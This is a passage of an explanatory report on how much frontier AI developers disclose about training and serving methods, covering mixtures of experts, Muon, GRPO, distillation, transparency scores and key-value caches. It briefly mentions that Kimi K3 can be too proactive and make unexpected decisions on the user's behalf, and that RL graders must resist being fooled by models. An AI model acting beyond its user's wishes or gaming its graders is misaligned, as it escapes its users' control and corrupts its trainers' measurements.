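# How secret frontier AI training methods are, and what job postings reveal about AI developers

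## How frontier models are made and served, and what a developer can keep secret

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A few developers (companies and institutes that train their own large models, often called labs) build them, and most treat much of their methodology as trade secrets. Yet rivals with less computing power are only months behind. This could mean that most of the secrets have got out, or that they matter less than the secrecy suggests, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

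A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which set the strength of the connections in a neural network. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time, based on the errors the network makes. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from over 30 countries, estimates that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The early stages mostly need chips and data, and the later ones need a lot of human labour.

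### From raw text to an answer

Few developers let outsiders see the whole process, but the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence does. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the institute's K2 Team, describes six models that are somewhat behind the frontier. The team released the weights, the pre-training data, the code, the logs of 58 training runs and 380 snapshots of the models saved during training. The largest model has 375 billion weights and uses about 23 billion of them at a time.

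The team began with pre-training. It assembled web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and text in many languages, and used software to split them into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the network predicts the next token from the ones before it, and the training software adjusts the network's weights according to the loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction was. The team trained the flagship on 15.1 trillion tokens this way, then on about another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including longer documents and records of AI agents at work.

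A developer can keep secret the architecture (how many layers there are and how they connect), the training settings and the proportions of the data. The settings cost money to find. A run this size is too expensive to repeat, so the K2 Team trained small models and extrapolated. The best learning rate, meaning the size of each adjustment, fell roughly as $N^{-1/2}$, where $N$ is the number of weights in use, so a model four times as large needs steps about half as big. For the batch size, the amount of text the network processes between adjustments, the team started near a figure that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had published for an earlier model. It compared scaled-down versions of that figure with batches half as large, saw the training loss drop by 2.7 to 5.1 per cent with the smaller batches, and halved its target. On text outside the training set, the smaller batches reduced the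 loss by about 1 per cent at best and increased it at one model size. A rival who reads this can skip some of those experiments, but cannot find the batch size in the finished weights alone.

The results of failed experiments are also valuable, because a developer that doesn't know about them may repeat the same mistakes. They are easy to keep secret, since hardly anyone publishes them anyway. Reports on new models show only what worked, according to Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an unusually frank account by a company that hosts and trains open models. Its engineers followed a published recommendation to make code a quarter of the training data, but their small model did markedly worse on English tests, so they cut the share to a tenth.

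Even open developers are vague about their training data. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek gives the exact layer counts, learning rates and batch sizes of its models, but describes the training text in only a couple of general paragraphs. It lists more than 32 trillion tokens of mathematics, code, web pages and long documents, but doesn't give the proportions.

A pre-trained model can continue a text, but it needs post-training to become a good assistant. One part of post-training is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good work written by people or other models. The other part is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training makes its higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The model works in an RL environment, which might be a sandboxed computer, a search engine or a simulated user, and a grader scores the outcome. The K2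 Team trained five copies of its flagship this way, each on its own kind of work (search, tool use and so on), and then merged their weights into one model in a few minutes. A final round of fine-tuning fixed weaknesses found in testing.

The tasks and the graders are the obvious things to hide at this stage. When answers are hard to check, DeepSeek has the model itself judge attempts against a written rubric, and also uses RL to make it a better judge. Publishing that idea reveals much less than publishing the rubrics would.

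Developers test models throughout this process, and their private tests are also a form of know-how. Some tests are very informal. For example, Hugging Face's engineers chatted with a half-finished model and noticed that it ignored their request to talk like a pirate, because the code that prepared the training data had been deleting every standing instruction.

Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model to answer users' requests. The model produces its answer one token at a time and keeps intermediate results in a cache to avoid computing them twice. DeepSeek stores much of this cache on disk, so that when a request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the model doesn't have to process that text again. One part of the cache is about eight times larger than the rest. Depending on the deployment, the engineers store all of that part, store snapshots of it at intervals,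 or store none of it and recompute it. Users see only the answer, the speed and the price, so a developer can easily keep its serving code secret.

### Know-how, data, chips and weights

Talk of a developer's "secrets" tends to run together four things that spread in quite different ways.

A model's weights are stored as a file, which takes up 758 gigabytes for the K2 flagship. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model, but they still cannot train the next one. Everyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights are free to download) is in this position. The K2 Team points out that the data and decisions behind such models are rarely released with the weights.

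Chips are physical, so nobody can copy them the way they can copy a file. Hugging Face used 384 chips for nearly a month to train a model with 3 billion weights. Bengio and colleagues say that training the largest models takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips running for weeks or months.

Data can be copied, but somebody has to collect, buy or generate it first. The rest is know-how, which consists of methods, settings and practical judgement. Know-how is very easy to pass on once someone has it, and engineers who change jobs take it with them, so developers bind their staff to secrecy.

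The categories of what a developer can keep secret overlap. Software generated about 10 trillion tokens of the K2 pre-training text, using pipelines that count as know-how to produce text that counts as data. The K2 team calls these pipelines the part of development that open releases most rarely disclose. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, blurs the categories more seriously because it turns ordinary access to a rival's model into training data. Bengio and colleagues note that distillation can spread capabilities even from closed models, but cannot advance the frontier because it needs a stronger model to learn from.

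### Know-how that is hard to write down

Some know-how does not spread even when nobody is hiding it. The sociologist Harry Collins studied this problem in physics for decades. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) defines tacit knowledge as what scientists can pass on through personal contact but cannot, or do not, set out in formulas, diagrams or instructions. Collins counts deliberate concealment as one kind, but the other kinds are unintentional. For example, the expert may not realise that a habit matters, or the learner may not know what to ask.

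Collins's classic example is a gas laser. For his earlier study *The TEA Set* (1974), he visited seven British laboratories that had built or were building copies of a Canadian design. Nobody he spoke to had managed to build one from written sources alone, though there was plenty to read. Even the people with working lasers did not fully understand them. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be extremely precise. A second laboratory found the machining impossible, while a third built a working laser using lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes.

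Engineers face much the same trouble when a training run is unstable. The loss should fall smoothly for weeks, but occasionally it jumps, which engineers call a loss spike. Near step 199,555 of the K2 flagship's training, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team's software reloaded the snapshot from step 199,500, and the loss spiked again in nearly the same place. Six attempts reached step 199,538, and the loss spiked there in five of them. The run finally got through after going back to step 196,000. The trouble then reappeared further on, and the software reloaded the snapshot from step 200,500 more than forty times before a return to step 200,000 cleared it.

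The team gives no rule for choosing 196,000 over 198,000. It deliberately lets the software repeat itself, so that repeated failure alerts an engineer, "who then decides how far to roll back". The team went back beyond the latest snapshot 40 times during the flagship's pre-training, once by 4,217 steps. It also checked whether the size of the adjustments calculated for the network gave early warning of a spike, and found a signal only in the last ten steps before one.

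Theory does not yet fully explain loss spikes, which many developers have documented. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that replaying the same text from different snapshots of the model did not reproduce the spikes, so bad text alone cannot be the cause. DeepSeek's engineers traced their own spikes to extreme values in the layers that route each token to specialised parts of the network. Their two fixes were to choose the routes with a slightly older copy of the weights and to cap the extreme values. They published both in *DeepSeek-V4*, but wrote that why they work remains an open question. A rival can now copy the fixes, but will have to find its own solution if they fail on a different network.

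Hugging Face had a fault that did not show up in the loss. About 1 trillion tokens into a planned 11 trillion, the model scored worse than an older, smaller one had at the same point. The engineers knew this only because they had kept the older model's snapshots. They had also tested almost every other change, so they suspected the code that splits the model across chips. That code had been giving each chip the same random seed, so parts of the network that should have started with different values started with correlated ones. They found the bug within a day and started the run over. A team with the same written recipe, but no snapshots or record of earlier tests, would probably have trained a mediocre model without knowing why.

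The bug is now described in print, so anyone can check for it in a minute. Much tacit knowledge gives a developer only a temporary lead, because somebody notices it and writes it down or builds it into software that others can use.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

Developers used to publish much more. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), gives the number of layers, batch size and learning rate for eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion weights. The largest had 96 layers and a batch size of 3.2 million tokens. OpenAI trained each model on 300 billion tokens.

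Three years later OpenAI published the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI confirmed that GPT-4 was a Transformer (the standard design for language models), trained on public and licensed data and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback. It gave no further details about the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used), dataset construction or training method, citing the "competitive landscape" and the safety implications of large models. It planned to share more with selected third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

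OpenAI's new secrecy extends even to the parts of GPT-4's training that it explained. It predicted the model's final loss from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute, using the formula $L(C) = aC^b + c$, where $C$ is the compute, $L$ is the loss, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted to the smaller runs. The graph of this result sets GPT-4's compute to 1, so it shows that the method works without revealing how large the run was.

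Not all other developers followed. Disclosure in 2026 ranges from almost nothing to the K2 Team's release of 21.6 terabytes of training data, and researchers now score developers on how much they disclose.

### What depends on the answer

Secrecy matters for competition because it could make a lead last longer. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with small budgets catch up with the frontier, assuming that better hardware and algorithms reach everyone. The paper includes the caveat that catching up could slow down substantially if a frontier company can stop its data and algorithms from spreading.

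Export controls on chips, such as the American limits on sales to China, affect only one of the four things. They work best against a rival that has the know-how and lacks only the hardware. If the rival also lacks know-how, each leaked method helps it get more out of the chips it has, so guarding methods becomes part of the same policy. Distillation weakens both the export controls and the secrecy.

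Outside safety researchers also need to know the training methods so they can trace a model's bad behavior to its cause. When a model deceives or flatters its users, the cause may lie in the pre-training text, the examples it was trained to imitate, or a grader that rewarded the wrong thing. Researchers who can only query the finished model will struggle to tell which. But OpenAI's safety argument for secrecy has some force, because publishing these details for auditors also helps people who want to copy the model.

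Three questions follow. How much of the know-how for training and serving frontier models do people outside the leading developers already have? Does gathering the training data, especially the human-written examples and the RL tasks, take new inventions, or mainly money and management? What can an outsider learn about a developer's methods from job postings, since even a secretive developer and its data suppliers have to advertise for staff?

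## What has been published about training methods

Most of the public information about how to train large models comes from developers who are trying to catch up. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V4, it estimated that its best model was about three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning, and *DeepSeek-V4* gives the training settings it used. The K2 Team and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also describe their methods at length, and Z.ai, Alibaba and NVIDIA publish technical reports too. These developers largely agree on how to build and pre-train a model but agree less on what to do after pre-training, and most of them publish little about their data.

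### Mixtures of experts

An ordinary ("dense") network uses every weight to process every token. The largest open-weight models are mixtures of experts instead. Their layers contain hundreds of small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The amount of computation depends mainly on the weights in use, so a developer can add experts to give the model more room for knowledge without adding much computation per token.

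| Model | Weights (billions) | In use per token (billions) | Routed experts per layer | Picked per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon flagship | 375 | 23 | 192 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 | 13 | 256 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 | 49 | 384 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 | 104 | 896 | 16 |

The expert counts for Kimi K3 come from Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), and the 104 billion figure comes from the abstract of the technical report, also titled *Kimi K3* (2026).

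The K2 Team has a fairly good test of how much this design saves. It trained a dense model with 32 billion weights and a sparse one with 36 billion on the same data. The sparse model uses about a seventh as many weights per token, yet it came within a few points of the dense model on every benchmark. The test isn't perfectly clean, because the sparse model also had two new components in its attention layers (the parts of the network that relate each token to earlier ones).

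Without correction, routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts, so the others learn little and the chips that hold the overused experts become a bottleneck. DeepSeek corrects this by adjusting a bias on each expert's routing score in steps of 0.001, and adds a very small penalty for imbalance within a single text. In V4's first three expert layers, it replaces the learned router with a fixed function of the token. Moonshot AI sets the allocation directly from the distribution of the router's scores, which removes one sensitive setting.

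These developers often borrow from each other. The K2 Team took the layer counts and widths of three of its dense models from Alibaba's Qwen3, and based its expert layers on an earlier DeepSeek design. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) cites both that design and DeepSeek's V4. *What Broke & Why* (2026) traces each decision in the architecture of Alibaba's later Qwen3.5 to a paper, an experiment or a measured number. So outsiders can often learn the reasons for a design as well as the design itself.

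### A new optimizer

The optimizer is the rule that turns the network's errors into adjustments of its weights. For years the usual choice was Adam or its variant AdamW, which set each weight's step size separately, based on that weight's past errors. Muon, which Keller Jordan and collaborators described in a 2024 blog post, computes the adjustment for a whole matrix of weights together. If the averaged adjustment for a layer is a matrix $M$ with singular value decomposition $M = U\Sigma V^\top$, Muon applies roughly $UV^\top$. It discards the sizes in $\Sigma$ and keeps the directions, so that a few large directions don't dominate the adjustment.

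By July 2025 Moonshot AI had used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights that is unrelated to the K2 Team's models. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes how the company added a technique to keep the attention layers stable and then pre-trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. DeepSeek adopted Muon for V4 and published its settings, including a momentum of 0.95 and a weight decay of 0.1. It also rescaled every update to a typical size of 0.18 so that it could reuse learning rates meant for AdamW.

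Know-how may spread less freely than this suggests. *Dion3* (2026), which aims to make such optimizers more efficient and flexible, attributes Moonshot AI's success with Muon partly to luck. Muon needs each matrix whole, but large training runs split the weights across many chips. Older releases of the standard training software happened to leave most matrices whole, but newer releases have dropped that layout. Moonshot AI's network also consisted mostly of small matrices, and its way of dividing the work between chips suited Muon. A team that used Muon with a different network and newer software could find it much slower.

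DeepSeek had to write its own scheme for assigning whole matrices to chips, which it also published. The scheme typically uses less than 10 per cent extra memory. Researchers are still finding side effects, including the one described in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026).

### Arithmetic with four bits

Training software usually stores numbers in 16 or 32 bits. Using fewer bits saves memory and time but requires coarser rounding. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have both used four-bit weights, though only after pre-training. Four bits can represent at most 16 values, so each block of 32 weights also shares a scale factor.

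During post-training, DeepSeek keeps a 32-bit master copy of the experts' weights. Its software rounds this copy to four bits, converts the result to an eight-bit format, and computes with that. It then applies the training adjustments to the master copy as if no rounding had happened. The model therefore adapts to rounding errors before it reaches users. Because the eight-bit format holds the four-bit values exactly, DeepSeek could keep its existing eight-bit training software. Moonshot AI introduces rounding at supervised fine-tuning, with four-bit weights and eight-bit intermediate results.

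Small tricks can matter a great deal in training. *Kimi K3*, Diogenes's independent study notes on Moonshot AI's technical report, gives an example. One kind of layer in Kimi K3 keeps a running memory that fades with each token, and the fast way to train it involves dividing by the accumulated fading. In an earlier model the fading had no limit, so the division could overflow, and part of the calculation had to use a slower method.

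For K3 the engineers limited the fading to a factor of $e^{-5}$ per token, a change that anyone who has read about it can copy. Over a block of 16 tokens the worst case is $e^{-80}$. Its reciprocal, about $5.5 \times 10^{34}$, fits in a 16-bit format that goes up to about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. The engineers could then delete the slow route, and Diogenes credits the change with a roughly tenfold gain in how well the hardware is used.

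Late in development, an early version of K3 did most of the Moonshot AI team's work on optimising this kind of low-level chip code. Anyone who has K3's weights therefore has access to some of that scarce engineering skill.

### How large a model, and how much text

Before a big run, a developer has to decide how to divide its compute between a larger model and more text. The usual estimate is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

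where $C$ is the training compute, $N$ the number of weights in use and $D$ the number of tokens. Each weight costs about two operations per token when the network makes a prediction and about four when the software works backwards from the error.

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that dense models made the best use of a fixed amount of compute when trained on roughly 20 tokens per weight. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, or about 670 for each active weight (one used to process a given token), and V4-Flash on about 2,500 per active weight. Training a small model on this much data is an inefficient way to lower its loss, but the model is cheap to run. The 2022 rule also doesn't apply directly to mixture-of-experts models, because the ratio depends on which weights are counted. Counting all 1.6 trillion of V4-Pro's weights gives about 21 tokens per weight.

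The same formula lets outsiders estimate how much computation a developer used to train a model. Training took very roughly $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations for V4-Pro and $2.1 \times 10^{24}$ for the K2 flagship, against $3.2 \times 10^{23}$ for GPT-3. OpenAI withheld this number for GPT-4, but a developer can keep it secret only by also withholding the model's size or the amount of training text.

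Small experiments guide most of the other choices. The K2 Team trained four models, the largest nearly ten times the size of the smallest, on the same 22 trillion tokens. It scaled their settings together, and the four loss curves nearly coincided after normalisation, so a small run could predict a large one. Because small experiments can favour the wrong data mixture, the team chose its mixture by predicting benchmark scores at full scale, and ended up with more web text.

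Moonshot AI says Kimi K3 scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, meaning that K3's recipe gets roughly as much from one unit of compute as K2's got from two and a half. That figure combines the effects of the new architecture, training methods and data, so a rival that copies only the architecture should expect a smaller gain.

### Between pre-training and RL

Developers now use the term mid-training for the last part of next-token training, which uses better and longer texts. The K2 Team increased the amount of text its flagship model can handle at once from 8,000 tokens to 32,000, then 128,000 and finally 512,000. The learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak during the first of these steps. DeepSeek went from 4,000 tokens to a million in three steps, and Diogenes describes Kimi K3 going from 8,000 to a million in four stages. Both DeepSeek and the K2 Team include records of AI agents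 at work in mid-training, so their models have seen many of them before post-training begins.

After that the recipes diverge. DeepSeek makes specialists first. For each field, such as mathematics or coding, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on good examples and then improves that copy with RL. It then merges more than ten specialists into one model by on-policy distillation, which minimises

$$\sum_i w_i \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}).$$

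Here $\pi_\theta$ is the final model, $\pi_{E_i}$ is the $i$-th specialist, $w_i$ is its weight in the sum, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. In practice the final model writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards those of the relevant specialist. The specialists are DeepSeek's own models, not a rival's. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 in much the same way, with nine specialists by Diogenes's count.

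The K2 Team, which merged its specialists' weights directly, did most of its supervised fine-tuning at the end, on 330 billion tokens. DeepSeek argues that merging weights often makes a model worse, while the K2 Team found that its merging method kept most of what each specialist had gained. The two teams worked with different models and tasks, so their results don't show which method is better, but a newcomer can choose between two methods that work.

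### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

RL is easiest when software can check the answer, for instance by running a program against tests or comparing a number with the known solution. For V4's specialists, DeepSeek used group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which it had introduced in 2024. Older methods trained a second network to predict how well the model would do, so that the software could tell a good attempt from an average one. GRPO drops the second network and instead has the model attempt the same task several times, so that the software can compare the attempts with each other.

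Suppose the model makes $G$ attempts, which earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Take eight attempts at a mathematics problem, of which two are correct. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so the mean reward is $2/8 = 0.25$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. Training makes the two correct attempts more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. (Software that divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the standard deviation gets +1.62 and −0.54, the sort of detail that a written recipe easily omits.)

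The software then scores each token $t$ of attempt $i$ as

$$s_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \bar{\rho}_{i,t}A_i\big).$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that the updated model gives to the token, divided by the probability that the model gave it when it made the attempt, and $\bar{\rho}_{i,t}$ is the same ratio kept between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. The software averages the scores within each attempt and then across all $G$ attempts, and adjusts the weights to increase the result. Limiting the ratio prevents overreaction. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, once a token in a correct attempt has become 20 per cent more likely, making it likelier still brings no further benefit. Many versions also subtract a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier copy of the model.

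If all eight attempts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every numerator is zero. (The standard deviation is zero too, so the software adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The advantages are therefore all zero, and the model learns nothing from that task, even though the eight attempts used computing time.

This makes the choice of tasks important. If the model solves a task with probability $p$, all eight attempts get the same score with probability $p^8 + (1-p)^8$. At $p = 0.5$ that is under 1 per cent, and at $p = 0.25$ about 10 per cent. At $p = 0.01$ it is 92 per cent, so nearly all the effort is wasted. Useful tasks are ones the model solves only some of the time, so the developer needs harder ones as the model improves. The training formula is short and public, but building a stock of tasks at the right difficulty, with graders that the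 model can't fool, takes much more work.

The attempts also have to differ from each other. When the K2 Team applied its mathematics RL to a late snapshot of its smallest model, the model settled on too narrow a range of answers, a failure called entropy collapse. The team worked around this by alternating between mathematics and coding. *K2-Horizon* describes this solution, but it was made for one model, and another team might need a different one.

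### What is missing

Even the detailed reports have gaps, the largest of which is about data. DeepSeek names the kinds of text it used but not the proportions. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) opens with a total of 25 trillion tokens, including more than 3 trillion that are new since the previous generation, but a rival couldn't work out from that total what to collect. The K2 Team publishes its pre-training data, but for the later stages it mainly offers the software that produced the data, which readers would have to rerun to get the data.

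Data work also takes many people. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026), on a state-backed Korean model, credits 20 people with data engineering, 18 with model engineering and two with running the computers. The list doesn't show how long anyone worked, but it suggests that data engineering, the least-documented part of the job, is about as large as model engineering, the best-documented part.

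RL tasks are the second gap. DeepSeek explains how it grades answers that are hard to check, but publishes neither the tasks nor the rubrics. According to Diogenes, Moonshot AI has released the sandbox software in which its agents practised, along with other engineering code. Developers still need tasks to use a sandbox for training, and the K2 Team also released pipelines that generate them. Bengio and colleagues observe that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, so this gap probably matters more each year.

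The third gap is information about failed runs. DeepSeek describes its two fixes for loss spikes, but otherwise mentions only that going back to an earlier snapshot had not been enough. Moonshot AI's training run for Kimi K2 had no loss spikes, but readers can't tell how many less stable runs came before it.

The last gap is how developers train a model's character and what it should refuse. *DeepSeek-V4* has no section on either. The K2 Team tests its finished models for safety, but none of its five RL specialists was trained for safety or character. They were trained for search, office work, tool use, science, and following instructions (which included learning when not to answer).

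The best closed models may be furthest ahead in qualities that standard benchmarks hardly measure. Moonshot AI admits that Kimi K3, despite its high scores, is still clearly worse to use than the two strongest closed models it tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. It also warns that K3 can be too proactive and make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf. Without good measurements, a rival may find these qualities hard to improve even if it knows that something is wrong.

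### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of disclosure about their flagship models. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14.

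The companies were most secretive about their training data, training compute, how people use their models and how that use affects society. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by four of the researchers, adds that only IBM gives outsiders enough detail to replicate its training data. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlaps with the tests whose results it reports.

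The fall in the average score from 58 to 40 overstates how much more secretive companies have become. The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025, which makes the scores hard to compare, and they also scored a different set of companies. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new to the index. Based on the published scores, these four averaged about 22 and the other nine companies about 49, so about half of the fall comes from the change in which companies were scored. In 2024, every company submitted a report on its own practices. In 2025, six did not, and the researchers had to collect the information themselves. Mistral was one of the six, and its score fell from 55 to 18.

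Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, one of the most transparent companies, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but withheld it in 2025. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 models, and the company's score fell from 60 to 31. Google published its Gemini 2.5 report late.

A company can publish a lot of know-how and still score low. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release weights, and they averaged only 30. The index covers the whole life of a model, including usage policies, energy use and economic impact. Only 34 of the indicators are about how companies build their models, and 29 of those concern data and compute, which leaves five for everything else. If DeepSeek published all its learning rates, its score would barely change. This mix of indicators is reasonable for judging whether a company is accountable, but it makes the index at best a rough guide to whether a rival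 could copy the company's methods. The exception is data, where the index confirms that nearly every company is secretive.

### What a public recipe proves about closed developers

The open reports show that a developer can come close to the best closed models at programming without a secret architecture or optimizer. Moonshot AI used the methods described here to train Kimi K3, which scored 67.5 on DeepSWE, a set of software tasks, in the company's own tests in July 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 70 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73. Other developers would also need the data, which Moonshot AI has not described in the same detail, so the published methods might not be enough for them to match this result.

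Published methods don't prove that closed developers work the same way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may use much the same methods with more chips and better data, or they may have methods that nobody outside has thought of. There is some evidence of overlap. DeepSeek credits a 2025 OpenAI publication for one of its two fixes for loss spikes, the cap on extreme values, so at least one closed developer has worked on the same problem in the same way. But developers choose what to publish, and they are more likely to release a method that no longer gives them much advantage. The published overlap is therefore weak evidence about their newest methods.

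The open models' weak areas are a better clue, though an ambiguous one. Kimi K3 trails by much more on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, where it scored 43.5 without tools against Fable 5's 53.3. DeepSeek likewise found that V4 still trailed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on tests of knowledge. A model's knowledge depends heavily on its size and its training text, so this pattern fits the view that closed developers mainly have more compute and better data. The pattern would look much the same if they had a secret method that helped models learn more from the same text.

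Moonshot AI's scaling efficiency rose about 2.5 times in the year between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. A closed developer that made similar gains and published nothing could be a year ahead in method. Its rivals would see a better model, but they couldn't tell from published reports whether the developer had found the same improvements, found different ones, or just spent more.

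## What is known about serving methods

Two companies can run the same open-weight model on the same chips at very different costs. When DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis began measuring how well freely available software could run it. On AMD's MI355X chip, each user at first got one or two tokens per second, which is slower than most people read. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that AMD's engineers increased the total number of tokens produced per second for all users more than a hundredfold within about a month.

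That figure overstates the value of skill, because the first version barely worked. Nvidia's B200 had good software from the first day, but its throughput for the same electrical power still rose by a factor of about 1.7 in six weeks.

Mistakes in serving a model can be hard to notice. One of Nvidia's programs for serving models assumed that the network's internal vectors had 4,096 numbers, but V4-Pro's have 7,168. The program stopped with an error, and Nvidia's engineers removed the check that raised it but did not fix the cause. For over a week, the program ran on its default settings without crashing but produced invalid text, until SemiAnalysis wrote a fix.

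### The key-value cache

A server first processes the whole prompt at once, a phase called prefill, and then generates the answer token by token, a phase called decoding. In each attention layer, every token gets a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, which are short lists of numbers. The layer compares the newest token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, and mixes their values according to how well they match:

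$$\text{output}_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj}\, v_j, \qquad a_{tj} \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so they are what the server keeps in its cache, hence the name key-value cache. The chip has to read the whole cache for every new token. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, explain that the speed of decoding therefore depends mainly on how fast the chip can read its memory.

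DeepSeek-V3 shows how large the cache can get. The model has 61 layers with 128 attention heads each, and every head works with keys and values of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, ordinary attention would need

$$61 \times 128 \times (128 + 128) \times 2 = 3{,}997{,}696 \text{ bytes}$$

for each token, or about 4 megabytes. A conversation of 100,000 tokens would take up 400 gigabytes, the entire memory of five 80-gigabyte chips, for one user.

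V3 avoids this with multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in its previous model. A learned matrix compresses each token's internal state into a vector $c$ of 512 numbers, and the server stores only that. The key for head $i$ is $U_i c$, where $U_i$ is another learned matrix, and the values work the same way. The server doesn't even have to rebuild the old keys, because

$$q_i \cdot (U_i c) = (U_i^\top q_i) \cdot c.$$

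It can transform the one new query and compare it directly with the stored vectors. Another 64 numbers, shared by all the heads, carry the token's position. The cache then needs

$$61 \times (512 + 64) \times 2 = 70{,}272 \text{ bytes}$$

per token. The same conversation now fits in 7 gigabytes, about 57 times less.

Few large models still used ordinary attention by then. Most had groups of attention heads share their keys and values, so DeepSeek's real advantage was smaller than a comparison with ordinary attention suggests. Zhao and colleagues put the cache at 327,680 bytes per token for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 516,096 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, or 4.7 and 7.3 times as much as DeepSeek-V3.

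DeepSeek has since gone much further. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives a figure of 890 bytes per token for the long-range cache, which readers can reproduce from the published dimensions. Only four of the 40 layers create entries in this cache, and most of the others reuse them. Each entry takes 356 bytes, of which 288 hold 512 four-bit numbers with their scale factors and 68 hold an index that helps the model find relevant entries. Three of the four layers store one entry for every two tokens and the fourth stores one for every token, so each token needs 2.5 entries, or $2.5 \times 356 = 890$ bytes. A conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up 89 megabytes, plus a small cache for the most recent 128 tokens.

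Complicated caches make a model harder to serve. LMSYS (2026), the group behind the open-source serving program SGLang, had to keep five memory pools consistent with each other to support V4.

DeepSeek had to abandon one of the options in *DeepSeek-V4*, recomputing the short-range part of the cache instead of storing it. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, exact recomputation took too much compute to be practical in production, because it meant reprocessing 128 tokens for every layer in the network. DeepSeek now reprocesses 128 tokens in total and accepts slightly wrong values, which hardly affected the answers in its tests. A rival that had copied the method from the V4 report would have had to discover the problem on its own.

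### Keeping the chips busy

At every decoding step, the chip also has to read the model's weights. Reading them once for many users is much more efficient than reading them separately for each, so servers process requests in batches. But some answers are much longer than others. Suppose seven requests in a batch need 100 tokens each and an eighth needs 1,000. If the server waits for the longest to finish before starting a new batch, it generates only 1,700 of the 8,000 tokens it had room for, or 21 per cent. Continuous batching avoids this by starting a new request as soon as an old one finishes.

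This is standard practice, but it depends on the rest of the software. At launch, a second AMD program could serve V4-Pro to only one user at a time because its code gave the cache a single slot. AMD later extended the program to handle 512 simultaneous requests.

Prefill and decoding also interfere with each other when they share a chip. Prefill mostly needs fast arithmetic, while decoding mostly needs fast memory, and a long prompt can delay other users' answers. DeepSeek therefore runs the two phases on separate groups of chips. Huawei sells two versions of its Ascend 950 chip, a cheaper one for prefill and one with faster memory for decoding and training.

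Mixture-of-experts models add another choice, which is where to put the experts. If each chip holds only a few experts and receives tokens from many users, it reads those experts' weights once for a larger batch and has more memory left for caches. The cost is network traffic, since every token has to travel to its experts and back in every layer. Zhao and colleagues calculated the resulting speed limit for V3. With 32 tokens per chip, nine destinations per token, about 7,000 numbers to send, one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back, and a network that carries 50 gigabytes per second, the traffic takes

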